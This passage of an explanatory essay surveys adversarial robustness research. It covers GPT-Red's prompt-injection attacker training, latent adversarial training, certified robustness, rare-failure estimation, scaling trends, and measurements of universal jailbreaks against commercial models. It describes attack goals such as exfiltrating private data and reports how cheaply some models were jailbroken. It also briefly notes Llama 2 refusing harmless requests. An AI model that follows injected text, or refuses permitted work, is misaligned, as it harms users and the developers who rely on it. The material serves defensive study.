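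Each round starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or editing code, and a defender model to carry it out. The training program picks one place where outside text could enter, such as an email or a web page, and gives an attacker model a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to a stranger. The attacker writes a text for that place, tries it on the defender, and revises it based on the result. Automatic checks reject the final attack if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise the program inserts the text and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so it can't succeed by refusing everything. The program then updates both models and starts again.

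When OpenAI used only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, since one kind that worked was enough to earn rewards. With many defenders that were robust to different attacks, the attacker did better by looking for each one's particular weaknesses. To check this, OpenAI trained an early attacker against nine fixed models, then took the attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the other eight. These attacks often failed, so the attacker had apparently tailored them to their targets.

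OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each broad kind of task, and all software tasks in which the model uses tools. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best case. When GPT-Red could adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6 on scenarios from a 2025 public competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for that competition, after a person corrected one grading mistake.

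These results counter much of the premise that rare cases carry almost no weight. GPT-5.6 trained on failures that nobody had to imagine in advance, and it also improved on tasks left out of the training.

But GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go, the victim trained in the nine-round defence also beat the adversaries it had met, then lost to new ones trained against its final version. A comparable test would hold GPT-5.6 fixed and train a new attacker against it for a long time. The 4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from an attacker that could revise its attempts but had never practised on GPT-5.6.

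In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) show how much the choice of attacker matters when an opponent slightly falsifies a simulated robot's sensor readings. The training settings that produced the strongest attacker against one robot's controller often produced a weak one against another, so the researchers tested each controller against 2,328 trained attackers. Earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

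OpenAI acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations, and getting models to give forbidden help. Most of the evidence therefore concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks.

### Disturbing the model's internal activity

Searching for text that breaks a model is hard partly because there is so much possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 inputs of just 20 tokens. A program also can't change a word by a tiny amount to see whether it is getting closer to a failure. It can, however, gradually adjust a model's internal activity, which consists of numbers.

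Latent adversarial training attacks these numbers directly ("latent" refers to the internal activity). The developer runs an input x through the network's early layers, which turn it into a list of numbers f(x). A search then looks for a small change δ to the list that makes the remaining layers, g, give a bad answer. Finally, the developer updates the network's parameters θ so that it gives the right answer y despite the change. The objective is

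$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\leq\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

where ε limits the size of the change. This is the adversarial objective with the opponent moved inside the network.

The hope is that many different inputs cause a failure through the same internal pattern. Training the model to behave well when that pattern is active could then prevent the failure for all of them, including inputs nobody has found. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method to remove planted behaviours without knowing their triggers, and to defend models against classes of attack that were absent from training. They call it a promising tool for failures that developers haven't identified. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation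 of Refusal* (2025) describes a later version that steers the internal changes towards a particular harmful behaviour rather than any error.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) describes a form of latent training that uses statements about personality and no harmful requests. A search changes the model's internal activity to push it towards agreeing with an undesirable statement, and training teaches it to keep giving the desired answer (*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, 2026). *Latent Personality Alignment* reports about as much robustness as the usual form of latent training, with a thousandth of the examples. It says the usual form needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. If other researchers can reproduce the robustness result, it would be a clear case of training that carries over to failures nobody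 listed.

Latent training has been tested less at scale than the kind of search GPT-Red uses. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes latent training more efficient, but tests it only on models that sort texts into categories and leaves open-ended writing for future work.

The method is relevant to the premise that training data don't determine how a model behaves on other inputs, because it trains the model on internal states that no training input produces. But nobody knows how to choose the right set of states. Some changes within the limit ε correspond to no possible text, and learning to resist them may make the model less useful without any benefit. A very strange input may also change the internal activity by much more than ε.

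The developer also needs to know the right answer. For a safeguard this is fairly easy, since the model should keep refusing. With KataGo, changing the network's activity on an ordinary Go position would teach it to keep giving the answer for that position. It's hard to see how this would teach it to count the liberties of a ring.

### Opponents and partners of many kinds

An agent that trains only with copies of itself can learn habits that work with those copies but fail with other partners. For example, two cooks sharing a narrow kitchen can both walk around it clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either habit earns the same score in training. This is another example of underspecification, and training with varied partners addresses it by including some with whom the choice affects the score.

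The obvious way to find difficult partners for an agent is to reward an adversary when the agent does badly. In a contest such as Go, that adversary tries to win, but in a cooperative task it can make success impossible, and then the agent learns nothing. Suppose the agent and the adversary are two cooks who each choose a direction. They score 1 if they choose the same one and 0 if they collide, but −1 if the adversary walks out. An adversary rewarded for lowering the score will always walk out, and nothing the agent does can change the result.

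Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, call this self-sabotage. They prevent it by requiring the adversary's behaviour π_A to be a best response (BR) to at least one possible partner π′:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ O(\pi_A,\pi_V)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_A\in\mathrm{BR}(\pi')\ \text{for some}\ \pi'$$

Here π_V is the behaviour of the agent under attack (the victim), and O is the adversary's objective, such as a low score for the victim. Walking out of the kitchen is never the best response to any other agent, so an adversary that meets the condition must walk either clockwise or anticlockwise. If the victim always walks clockwise, the adversary walks anticlockwise. If the victim learns to choose each direction half the time, it scores 0.5 on average against any such adversary.

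This condition is hard to enforce directly, so Rational Policy Gradient adds another agent, called a manipulator. The adversary trains only to score well with the manipulator as its partner. The manipulator predicts how its play will affect what the adversary learns, and plays to make the adversary a bad match for the victim. The adversary therefore learns habits that would suit some partner but clash with the victim's. The researchers discard the manipulator after training.

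They tested this in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In a cramped kitchen, an agent trained with itself scored 240 when paired with its own copy. A rational adversary cut the score to 4.6 by walking anticlockwise around the kitchen, because the agent had learned to play with a partner that walked clockwise.

Rational adversaries also exposed a mistake in earlier work. Two older methods had trained agents that scored 220 and 240 with their own copies but only about 2 and 1 with each other. The agents were standing in front of the plate dispenser so that an unfamiliar partner couldn't finish a dish, but the low scores looked like evidence of very different strategies. With the rationality condition, the agents scored 240 with each other too, so this kitchen allows few truly incompatible strategies.

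Training with rational adversaries made agents more robust, but unevenly. In a game where two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour, an agent that had trained with itself scored 0.96 against an adversary that tried to lower its score, but only 0.16 against one that looked for strategies with which another agent did well and this one did badly. Training two agents to develop different strategies raised the 0.16 only to 0.25, while training against the second kind of adversary raised it to 0.84. A varied population therefore doesn't automatically protect an agent, and testing with only the first kind of adversary would not have revealed the problem.

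Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, prevent sabotage in another way. They first train a model to imitate many kinds of cooperative partner, and then freeze it. The adversary can only choose which partner the model imitates. It looks for a partner P that maximises the regret of the learning agent C:

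$$\mathrm{Regret}(P,C)=\mathbb{E}\left[V(P,P)-V(P,C)\right]$$

V is the score that two players earn together. A partner that scores 200 with its own copy and 40 with the agent gives a regret of 160. A partner that ruins every game scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0 and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it. When paired with real people in Overcooked, agents trained this way did better than agents from five earlier methods. But the imitation model learned from simulated players, and the adversary can find only the human habits that this model can imitate.

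These experiments used small two-player games. In a game like Go, trying to beat the victim is already rational, so the rationality condition makes no difference and Rational Policy Gradient reduces to ordinary adversarial training. Tseng and colleagues suggested training a Go program against a varied group of opponents, but that wasn't one of the three defences they tested. For a system with real enemies, the rationality condition may exclude the opponents that matter, because someone who wants to do damage may be glad to ruin the task.

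### Proofs within a set distance

Certified training lets a developer prove that no change to a particular input within a stated distance alters the network's answer. It is the only one of the four approaches that can close a gap entirely, though only within that distance.

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, is the leading method for large networks. The noise in each colour value has standard deviation σ. From the votes, the developer calculates a lower bound p_A on the probability of the most common answer and an upper bound p_B on the probability of the runner-up. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, gives the guaranteed distance as

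$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Changing the image by a distance δ shifts all its noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the top answer from the others, and the shift goes straight towards it. The share of the top answer then falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which stays above one half if δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The formula gives the same distance when p_B is 1 − p_A.

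If σ is 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, the distance is 0.64. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so changing every value by about 3 steps out of 255 would add up to that distance. The usual test for image classifiers allows changes of up to 8 steps in every value, which can add up to a distance of 1.74.

Guaranteeing a larger distance takes far more computation. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 99.3%, which gives a distance of 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the distance is still only 1.91. According to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), certifying one input typically takes tens or hundreds of thousands of runs.

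Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly, with a guarantee that no change to the image within a chosen distance will alter the label. Distance here is the sum of the changes to all the colour values, so taking one value from its darkest to brightest is a distance of 1.0. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for several earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10, and the table below shows the best of them.

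| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images, ordinary training (Mądry and colleagues) | 95.2% |
| Certified, total change up to 0.5 | 69.8% |
| Certified, total change up to 1.0 | 59.4% |
| Certified, total change up to 2.0 | 43.7% |
| Certified, total change up to 3.0 | 29.2% |

The 95.2% comes from a different network, so the comparison is rough, but the drop that comes with the guarantee is clearly large. An attacker who spreads a total change of 3.0 over the whole image can shift each value by only about a quarter of a step. Training on noisy images is essential, because the methods in the list that skipped it certified only 7–13%, about what guessing would achieve. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that its method certifies more images than standard smoothing and does so almost ten times faster.

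Smoothing can also give a false guarantee because it relies on a random sample. *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 false guarantees in a million images, and describes this as too high where security is critical. Its method instead limits the network's Lipschitz constant, the measure of steepness in the law of robustness. If no class's score can change by more than 1 per unit of change in the input, and the top score leads by 1, then no input change smaller than 0.5 can alter the answer. This guarantee doesn't depend on random sampling, and *LipNeXt* extends the approach to networks with a billion parameters.

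Certification addresses the premises about fragile features and gradient descent, because the proof applies to the finished network however it learned. If training produces a fragile network, the guaranteed distances will be small and the developer will know. But like adversarial training, certification covers only the changes the developer specified, which would not include ring attacks in Go.

Smoothing is even harder to apply to open-ended language. It needs a short list of possible answers so that one can win the vote, and 10,000 noisy copies of a question might produce 10,000 different essays. A developer could have a judge sort the essays into harmful and harmless, but the guarantee would then depend on the judge's accuracy. There is also no useful measure of distance. Adding the word "not" can reverse what a request means, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning unchanged, so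 inputs that should get the same answer don't lie within a set distance of each other. An attacker also has no reason to stay near any particular request.

### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

An estimate of how often a model fails would be useful even if nobody could find a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested whether such estimates are possible for language models with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code, and chose output tokens that each model produces for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. To find the true rates, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few to see most of these outputs even once.

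Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution q that makes the rare output more common, and then corrects for the change:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

M(x) is the model's output, t is the rare token, p is the original distribution, and the last factor is 1 when the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose q makes the inputs that lead to t a million times more likely, and t then appears in 1% of runs. Each appearance is weighted by one millionth, so the estimate is 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in 100 million. One of these methods adjusts the probability of each input token separately, while the other changes an input step by step and can account for combinations of tokens.

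The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal activity and need no input that produces t. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between t's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the activity on each input into two parts. Because it treats the parts as independent, it can combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial cases.

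Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by Quadratic Logit Decomposition. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton are nevertheless more interested in extrapolation. Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause failures, so training a model to lower the resulting estimate amounts to adversarial training. Extrapolation might work even where finding such inputs is hopeless. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash, a kind of scrambled code, finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. If a developer could similarly estimate the probability of a harmful output, training could reduce the estimate directly, which would account for failures that neither people nor programs had found. Wu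 and Hilton proposed this but did not try it.

Later work changes the ranking of the methods. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no failing input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, using true probabilities that a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without this adjustment and added their own method, which reaches a rare output in stages. At each stage, it keeps the internal states closest to producing the token and makes varied copies of them. If a tenth of the states pass each of eight stages, the estimate is 0.1^8, or one in 100 million.

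When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat the new method because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, since an estimate of zero could make a dangerous model look safe.

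All these experiments study single tokens produced by very small models. A developer could block a single token, but harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs, which an attacker can change. To catch a model that behaves well only during training, Wu and Hilton suggest a distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might receive. But if a developer weights all 10^94 possible inputs of 20 tokens equally, a single failing input has a probability of 10^−94. Ruling out such a failure would require an estimate accurate to that level, and the experiments so far stop at 10^−9. Concentrating the distribution on realistic text would require less precision, but it might give almost no probability to the input an attacker chooses.

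## Does robustness rise with size, computation and developers' effort?

Most experiments so far have tested a repair on systems of one size against attackers with a limited budget. Developers and attackers both keep getting larger models and more computing power, so a repair's success or failure today might not last. Size alone does not reliably protect language models, but larger models learn more from each attack they train on. The big recent improvements in deployed chatbots have come mainly from developers' work on safeguards, and they vary widely between companies and subjects.

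### Size alone

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters. They took the models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, and fine-tuned each one to sort texts into two classes. Some tasks required understanding language, such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review is positive. Others were mechanical, such as checking whether two passwords match or whether one word is longer than another.

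The researchers used three automated attacks, each of which searches for a short string that changes the model's answer when added to the text. They counted only texts the model had classified correctly before the attack, so its ordinary mistakes did not count as successful attacks.

On film reviews, one of the stronger attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Size seemed to help the Qwen models on two of their four classification tasks.

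Little of this showed up in ordinary accuracy, since the smallest Pythia model got at least 98% of unaltered emails right and the largest at least 99%. The results don't contradict the law of robustness, because that law gives only the minimum size a model needs to be robust.

Each attack attempt requires running the model, so attacking a larger model always takes more computation. To allow for this, Howe and colleagues divided the attacker's computation by the amount used to pretrain the target model. By this measure, larger models were still usually harder to attack, though not for every combination of model family, task and attack. For each model, the attack success rate rose smoothly as the attacker used more computation, so a success rate means little unless the tester also reports how much computation the attack used.

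Larger models can also be more vulnerable to some attacks. Howe and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks that exploit a model's ability to learn from its input were often more successful against larger models that accept longer inputs. This fits Gleave's guess that some kinds of attack will become a bigger problem as models become more capable.

### What larger models learn from attacks

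Howe and colleagues then trained the models to resist attacks. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 new attack examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and ordinary data. On several tasks the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved.

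Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation in total because each round used more. A larger model that began with an advantage kept it during training but did not extend it.

For rare-case gaps, it matters more whether the protection carries over to attacks absent from training. Models of every size that had trained on a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. Results varied more when the researchers moved the attack's string, which had always come at the end of the text in training. When the string came 90% of the way through, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably.

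Training against an attack helps a larger model somewhat more than a smaller one, but it still protects only against close variants of that attack. A person who had learned to ignore a meaningless string at the end of an email would presumably ignore one at the beginning too. KataGo's training on ring attacks also protected it only against close variants.

### Who gains more from extra computation

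Howe and colleagues also calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after the developer has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly along a straight line, which corresponds to

$$A = c\,D^{s}$$

A is the attacker's computation, D is the developer's computation on adversarial training, s is the slope of the line, and c is a number that differs from model to model. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double A to keep up each time the developer doubled D. For every model in the study, s was below 1, so the attacker could keep up by less than doubling A.

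Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5. Doubling the training computation then multiplies the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time by √2, or about 1.41. After ten doublings, the developer uses 1,024 times as much computation, while the attacker needs only 32 times as much. If the attacker's computation had also grown 1,024-fold, the attacker would succeed more than 2% of the time.

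Howe and colleagues nevertheless think defence might win in the long run, because c was higher for larger models. If a small model has c = 5 and the developer uses D = 100 units, the attacker needs 5 × √100 = 50 units, half as many as the developer. If a much larger model has c = 40 and the developer uses 400 units, the attacker needs 40 × √400 = 800 units, twice as many. Extra training on either model still favours the attacker, but in this example the larger model's higher c more than offsets that.

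That argument depends on c continuing to rise in models larger than those in the study, the largest of which are small by current standards. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training. But the researchers generated their training attacks with a computationally expensive method, and they suggest that methods needing less computation, such as latent adversarial training, could shift the slopes in the defender's favor.

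The slope compares how fast the attacker's and developer's compute grow, so a slope below 1 doesn't mean that attacking takes less compute in total. The developer trains once, whereas the attacker in these experiments had to run a new search for every text. A universal jailbreak removes that disadvantage because the attacker can reuse the result of one search.

### A ceiling for image classifiers

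Researchers have more experience with scaling up adversarial training on images. On CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in each pixel, the best accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% in the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues to about 71% by early 2024. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how much further scale could take it. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the results:

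$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{n^{\beta}} + E$$

L is the loss under attack, N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants the researchers estimated. Their full formula also adjusts b and E for the quality of the artificial images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither reduces E. Converting this loss into accuracy gives a ceiling of about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality.

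The best network in the study reached 74% after training on 300 million artificial images, which took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 operations, nearly a billion times as many. That would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 3,000 years.

An extrapolation over nine powers of ten could easily be wrong. The formula predicted the results for two sets of artificial images that the researchers had left out when fitting it, but those runs were no larger than the ones used to fit it. Better methods can also change the formula's constants. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing a better balance between network size and number of images. They conclude that progress depends on more efficient training and better network designs, because current methods improve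 far too slowly with scale.

To find out why the ceiling is at 90% and not 100%, they ran a small study in which people labeled attacked images that had fooled their best network. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the full set of attacked images, because about a tenth no longer fit their original labels. In one example, people no longer agreed that a picture showed a horse. CIFAR10 images are tiny, so even a change of 8 steps per pixel can sometimes make one object look more like another.

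The threat model in adversarial training assumes that a small enough change to an image leaves the right answer the same, but at this limit that is apparently false for about one image in ten. A network that still answers "horse" for such an image is marked correct, although people would reject that label. If all the mislabelled images are among the 26% that the best network got wrong, its real errors make up only about 16% of the images.

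The human study was small, and the two figures of 90% could match partly by luck. But if the estimate is about right, 100% is an unrealistic goal on this test, and a network that scores 90% might be as robust as a person, though only to small changes in pixels.

### More computation for each answer

A developer can also have the model reason for longer before it answers, without changing the model itself. Howe and colleagues, and Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), both cite 2025 work by Wojciech Zaremba and others in which this extra inference-time compute made attacks less successful. A plausible reason is that the model can use the time to work out what the user is really after and check the request against its rules.

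Attackers can also use more computation. Panfilov and colleagues cite other studies in which attackers succeeded more often when they used more computation to generate attacks or made more attempts. The value of the model's extra reasoning therefore depends on how quickly the attacker's costs rise compared with the cost of that reasoning, which the developer pays on every request, including harmless ones.

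More search helped the Go program KataGo only modestly against ring attacks, because it still relied on its network to evaluate the position at the end of each line of play, and the network misjudged rings. Search helped more against the attack that gains two free stones, where the mistake soon becomes apparent. By analogy, longer reasoning should help a chatbot that can normally recognise a request as forbidden but has been distracted from doing so, and should help less when the model has no sound way to judge the request.

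### When the attacker is also a model

An attack's success depends on the attacker's ability as well as the target's. Panfilov and colleagues measured both by having language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. Safety-trained models usually refuse to take part, so the researchers first removed the safety training from 22 open models, then used them to attack 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The attackers followed four published methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers analysed the results of whichever method worked best.

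As a measure of capability, Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. They found that the attack success rate (ASR) depends mainly on the gap between the attacker's score a and the target's score t:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\left[\mathrm{logit}(a)-\mathrm{logit}(t)\right]+b, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit turns a share between 0 and 1 into a number that can take any value, which lets a straight line fit the data. For a typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. When attacker and target have the same score, the formula predicts a success rate of about 31%. An attacker that scores 60% should succeed about 65% of the time against a target that scores 40%. If the scores are reversed, the predicted rate is about 10%.

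If the pattern holds, attackers whose ability stays the same, such as people, will succeed less and less often against new models. Panfilov and colleagues predict this for human testers, whom they treat as scoring 89.8% on the exam. But the formula also implies that existing models become easier to attack whenever a more capable open model appears. For example, if a deployed model scores 40%, attackers at the same level would succeed against it 31% of the time, but their success rate would rise to 65% once they could use a model that scores 60%.

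The forecast for human testers seems unreliable to me as a general rule, because a person who finds one exploit can reuse it on every later request, which the four methods don't do.

Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also point out that a model trained specifically to attack other models, as OpenAI's GPT-Red was, could be much more dangerous than its exam score suggests.

Four early Llama models from Meta were exceptions to the pattern. They were far more robust than expected from their exam scores, probably because of heavy safety training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Some of the early models' robustness came with a drawback, since the Llama 2 models are known for refusing harmless requests.

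### How long deployed models hold out

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests commercial models by trying to find universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies (2025) compared two models released six months apart. The institute's team broke the first in about 10 minutes with a known public attack. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long.

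Davies calls time a rough measure, and two models are weak evidence of a trend. The team also gets better with practice, so a model that takes as long to break as one did a year earlier may be better defended. But the team had broken every model it had tried, and Davies thought developers were still a long way from stopping dedicated attackers.

The Decoder reports that in a later test, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version. The six hours here and the seven hours in the earlier test are too close, and the tests too different, to tell whether the time needed is still rising.

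FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, measures the cost in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, its researchers combined known techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random attacks and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. In July 2026 they ran these attacks against four companies' leading models, with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of these domains.

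| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Expert judgement made a great difference for the two weaker models. On Grok, for example, 77% of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Robustness can also fall between versions, as random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

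### What a failed search shows

The zeros for Claude and GPT are good evidence that these models resist common public techniques better than the other two, because all four faced the same attacks. They are much weaker evidence that no universal jailbreak exists. By the rule of three, if 1,000 random attacks all fail, up to 0.3% of such attacks could still work. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 of them could still be working jailbreaks.

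FAR.AI's automated judge may also have missed some attacks that met the 75% threshold. In a check against human labels, it overlooked 23.6% of successful attacks. If that rate held throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69%. The judge rarely counted a failed attack as a success, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely too low than too high.

A more serious limitation is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. The $14,000 is therefore a lower bound only for the search method it used, and someone with a better method might pay much less.

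For example, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 with either set of attacks, yet the UK institute found one in six hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* reports that a universal jailbreak also got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero in the table, to help with cyberattacks.

This happened despite OpenAI's extensive search for such failures. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the model, reports over 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents. A single A100 would need about 80 years to do this. OpenAI says it will keep searching after release, and will reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreak that people report. The figure measures OpenAI's effort, but a claim that a developer can close the gap with enough effort would also require evidence of how much effort an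 outsider now needs to find a jailbreak.

More recent figures on prompt injection show a similar spread between companies. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan that gave attackers up to 15 tries. The attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

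Even 2.3% may not be low enough for a model that reads thousands of web pages and emails. If an attacker made ten sets of 15 tries, and each set had an independent 2.3% chance of success, at least one set would succeed about 21% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure could be lower, but Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

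### Size or safeguards

Newer models tend to be both more capable and better protected, which makes it hard to tell which change made them more robust. Comparing one model's results on different kinds of requests can separate the two. Davies describes a model that took the institute about five hours to break on biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. The model's size and intelligence were the same in both cases, but the developer had put extra work into biology. Davies says such work includes additional training and separate classifiers that detect harmful conversations.

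A model can lose most of its protection without losing capability. Panfilov and colleagues removed the safety training from their attacking models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, and the models kept their general abilities. According to a summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change, are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

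Comparisons between models are harder to interpret. The institute and Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people attacked many models. The models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness. But Panfilov and colleagues found that exam scores explained 83% of the variation in their target models' vulnerability, after excluding the four early Llama models.

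The two results may be compatible. In Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, attack success rates fell steeply only once the target was more capable than its attackers, and the human competitors may still have been more capable than the models. The fit looks better without the four exceptions, which are the models where safety training apparently mattered most. The more capable targets may also have had better safety training, so a close relationship between capability and robustness doesn't establish that capability made them robust.

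Size probably still matters because it makes training more effective. Howe and colleagues found the clearest benefit of size without new adversarial training in Qwen chatbots that their developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Each larger chatbot was more robust than the one before. They attribute this to larger models learning more from the same safety training. Making a model bigger without training it to resist attacks is therefore likely to add little robustness, but the same safety training may achieve more on a bigger model.

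The safeguards that account for the jump from 10 minutes to seven hours differ from a repair of the model, because a separate classifier can block a harmful answer while the model behind it remains just as likely to produce one. That may be enough for a chatbot's users. But the classifier can have rare-case gaps of its own, covers only the subjects its developer chose, and can't fix failures of competence such as KataGo's.

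### Rating the jailbreaks that remain

Since some jailbreaks will get through, companies have started to work out which ones to address first. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale resembles an earlier draft that Anthropic released with its model Claude Fable 5.

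Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a scale that gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. The first two measure severity by how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do and how many kinds of attack it helps with. The other two measure likelihood by how easy the jailbreak is to use and how easy it is to find. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the first score limits how far the others can move that rating.

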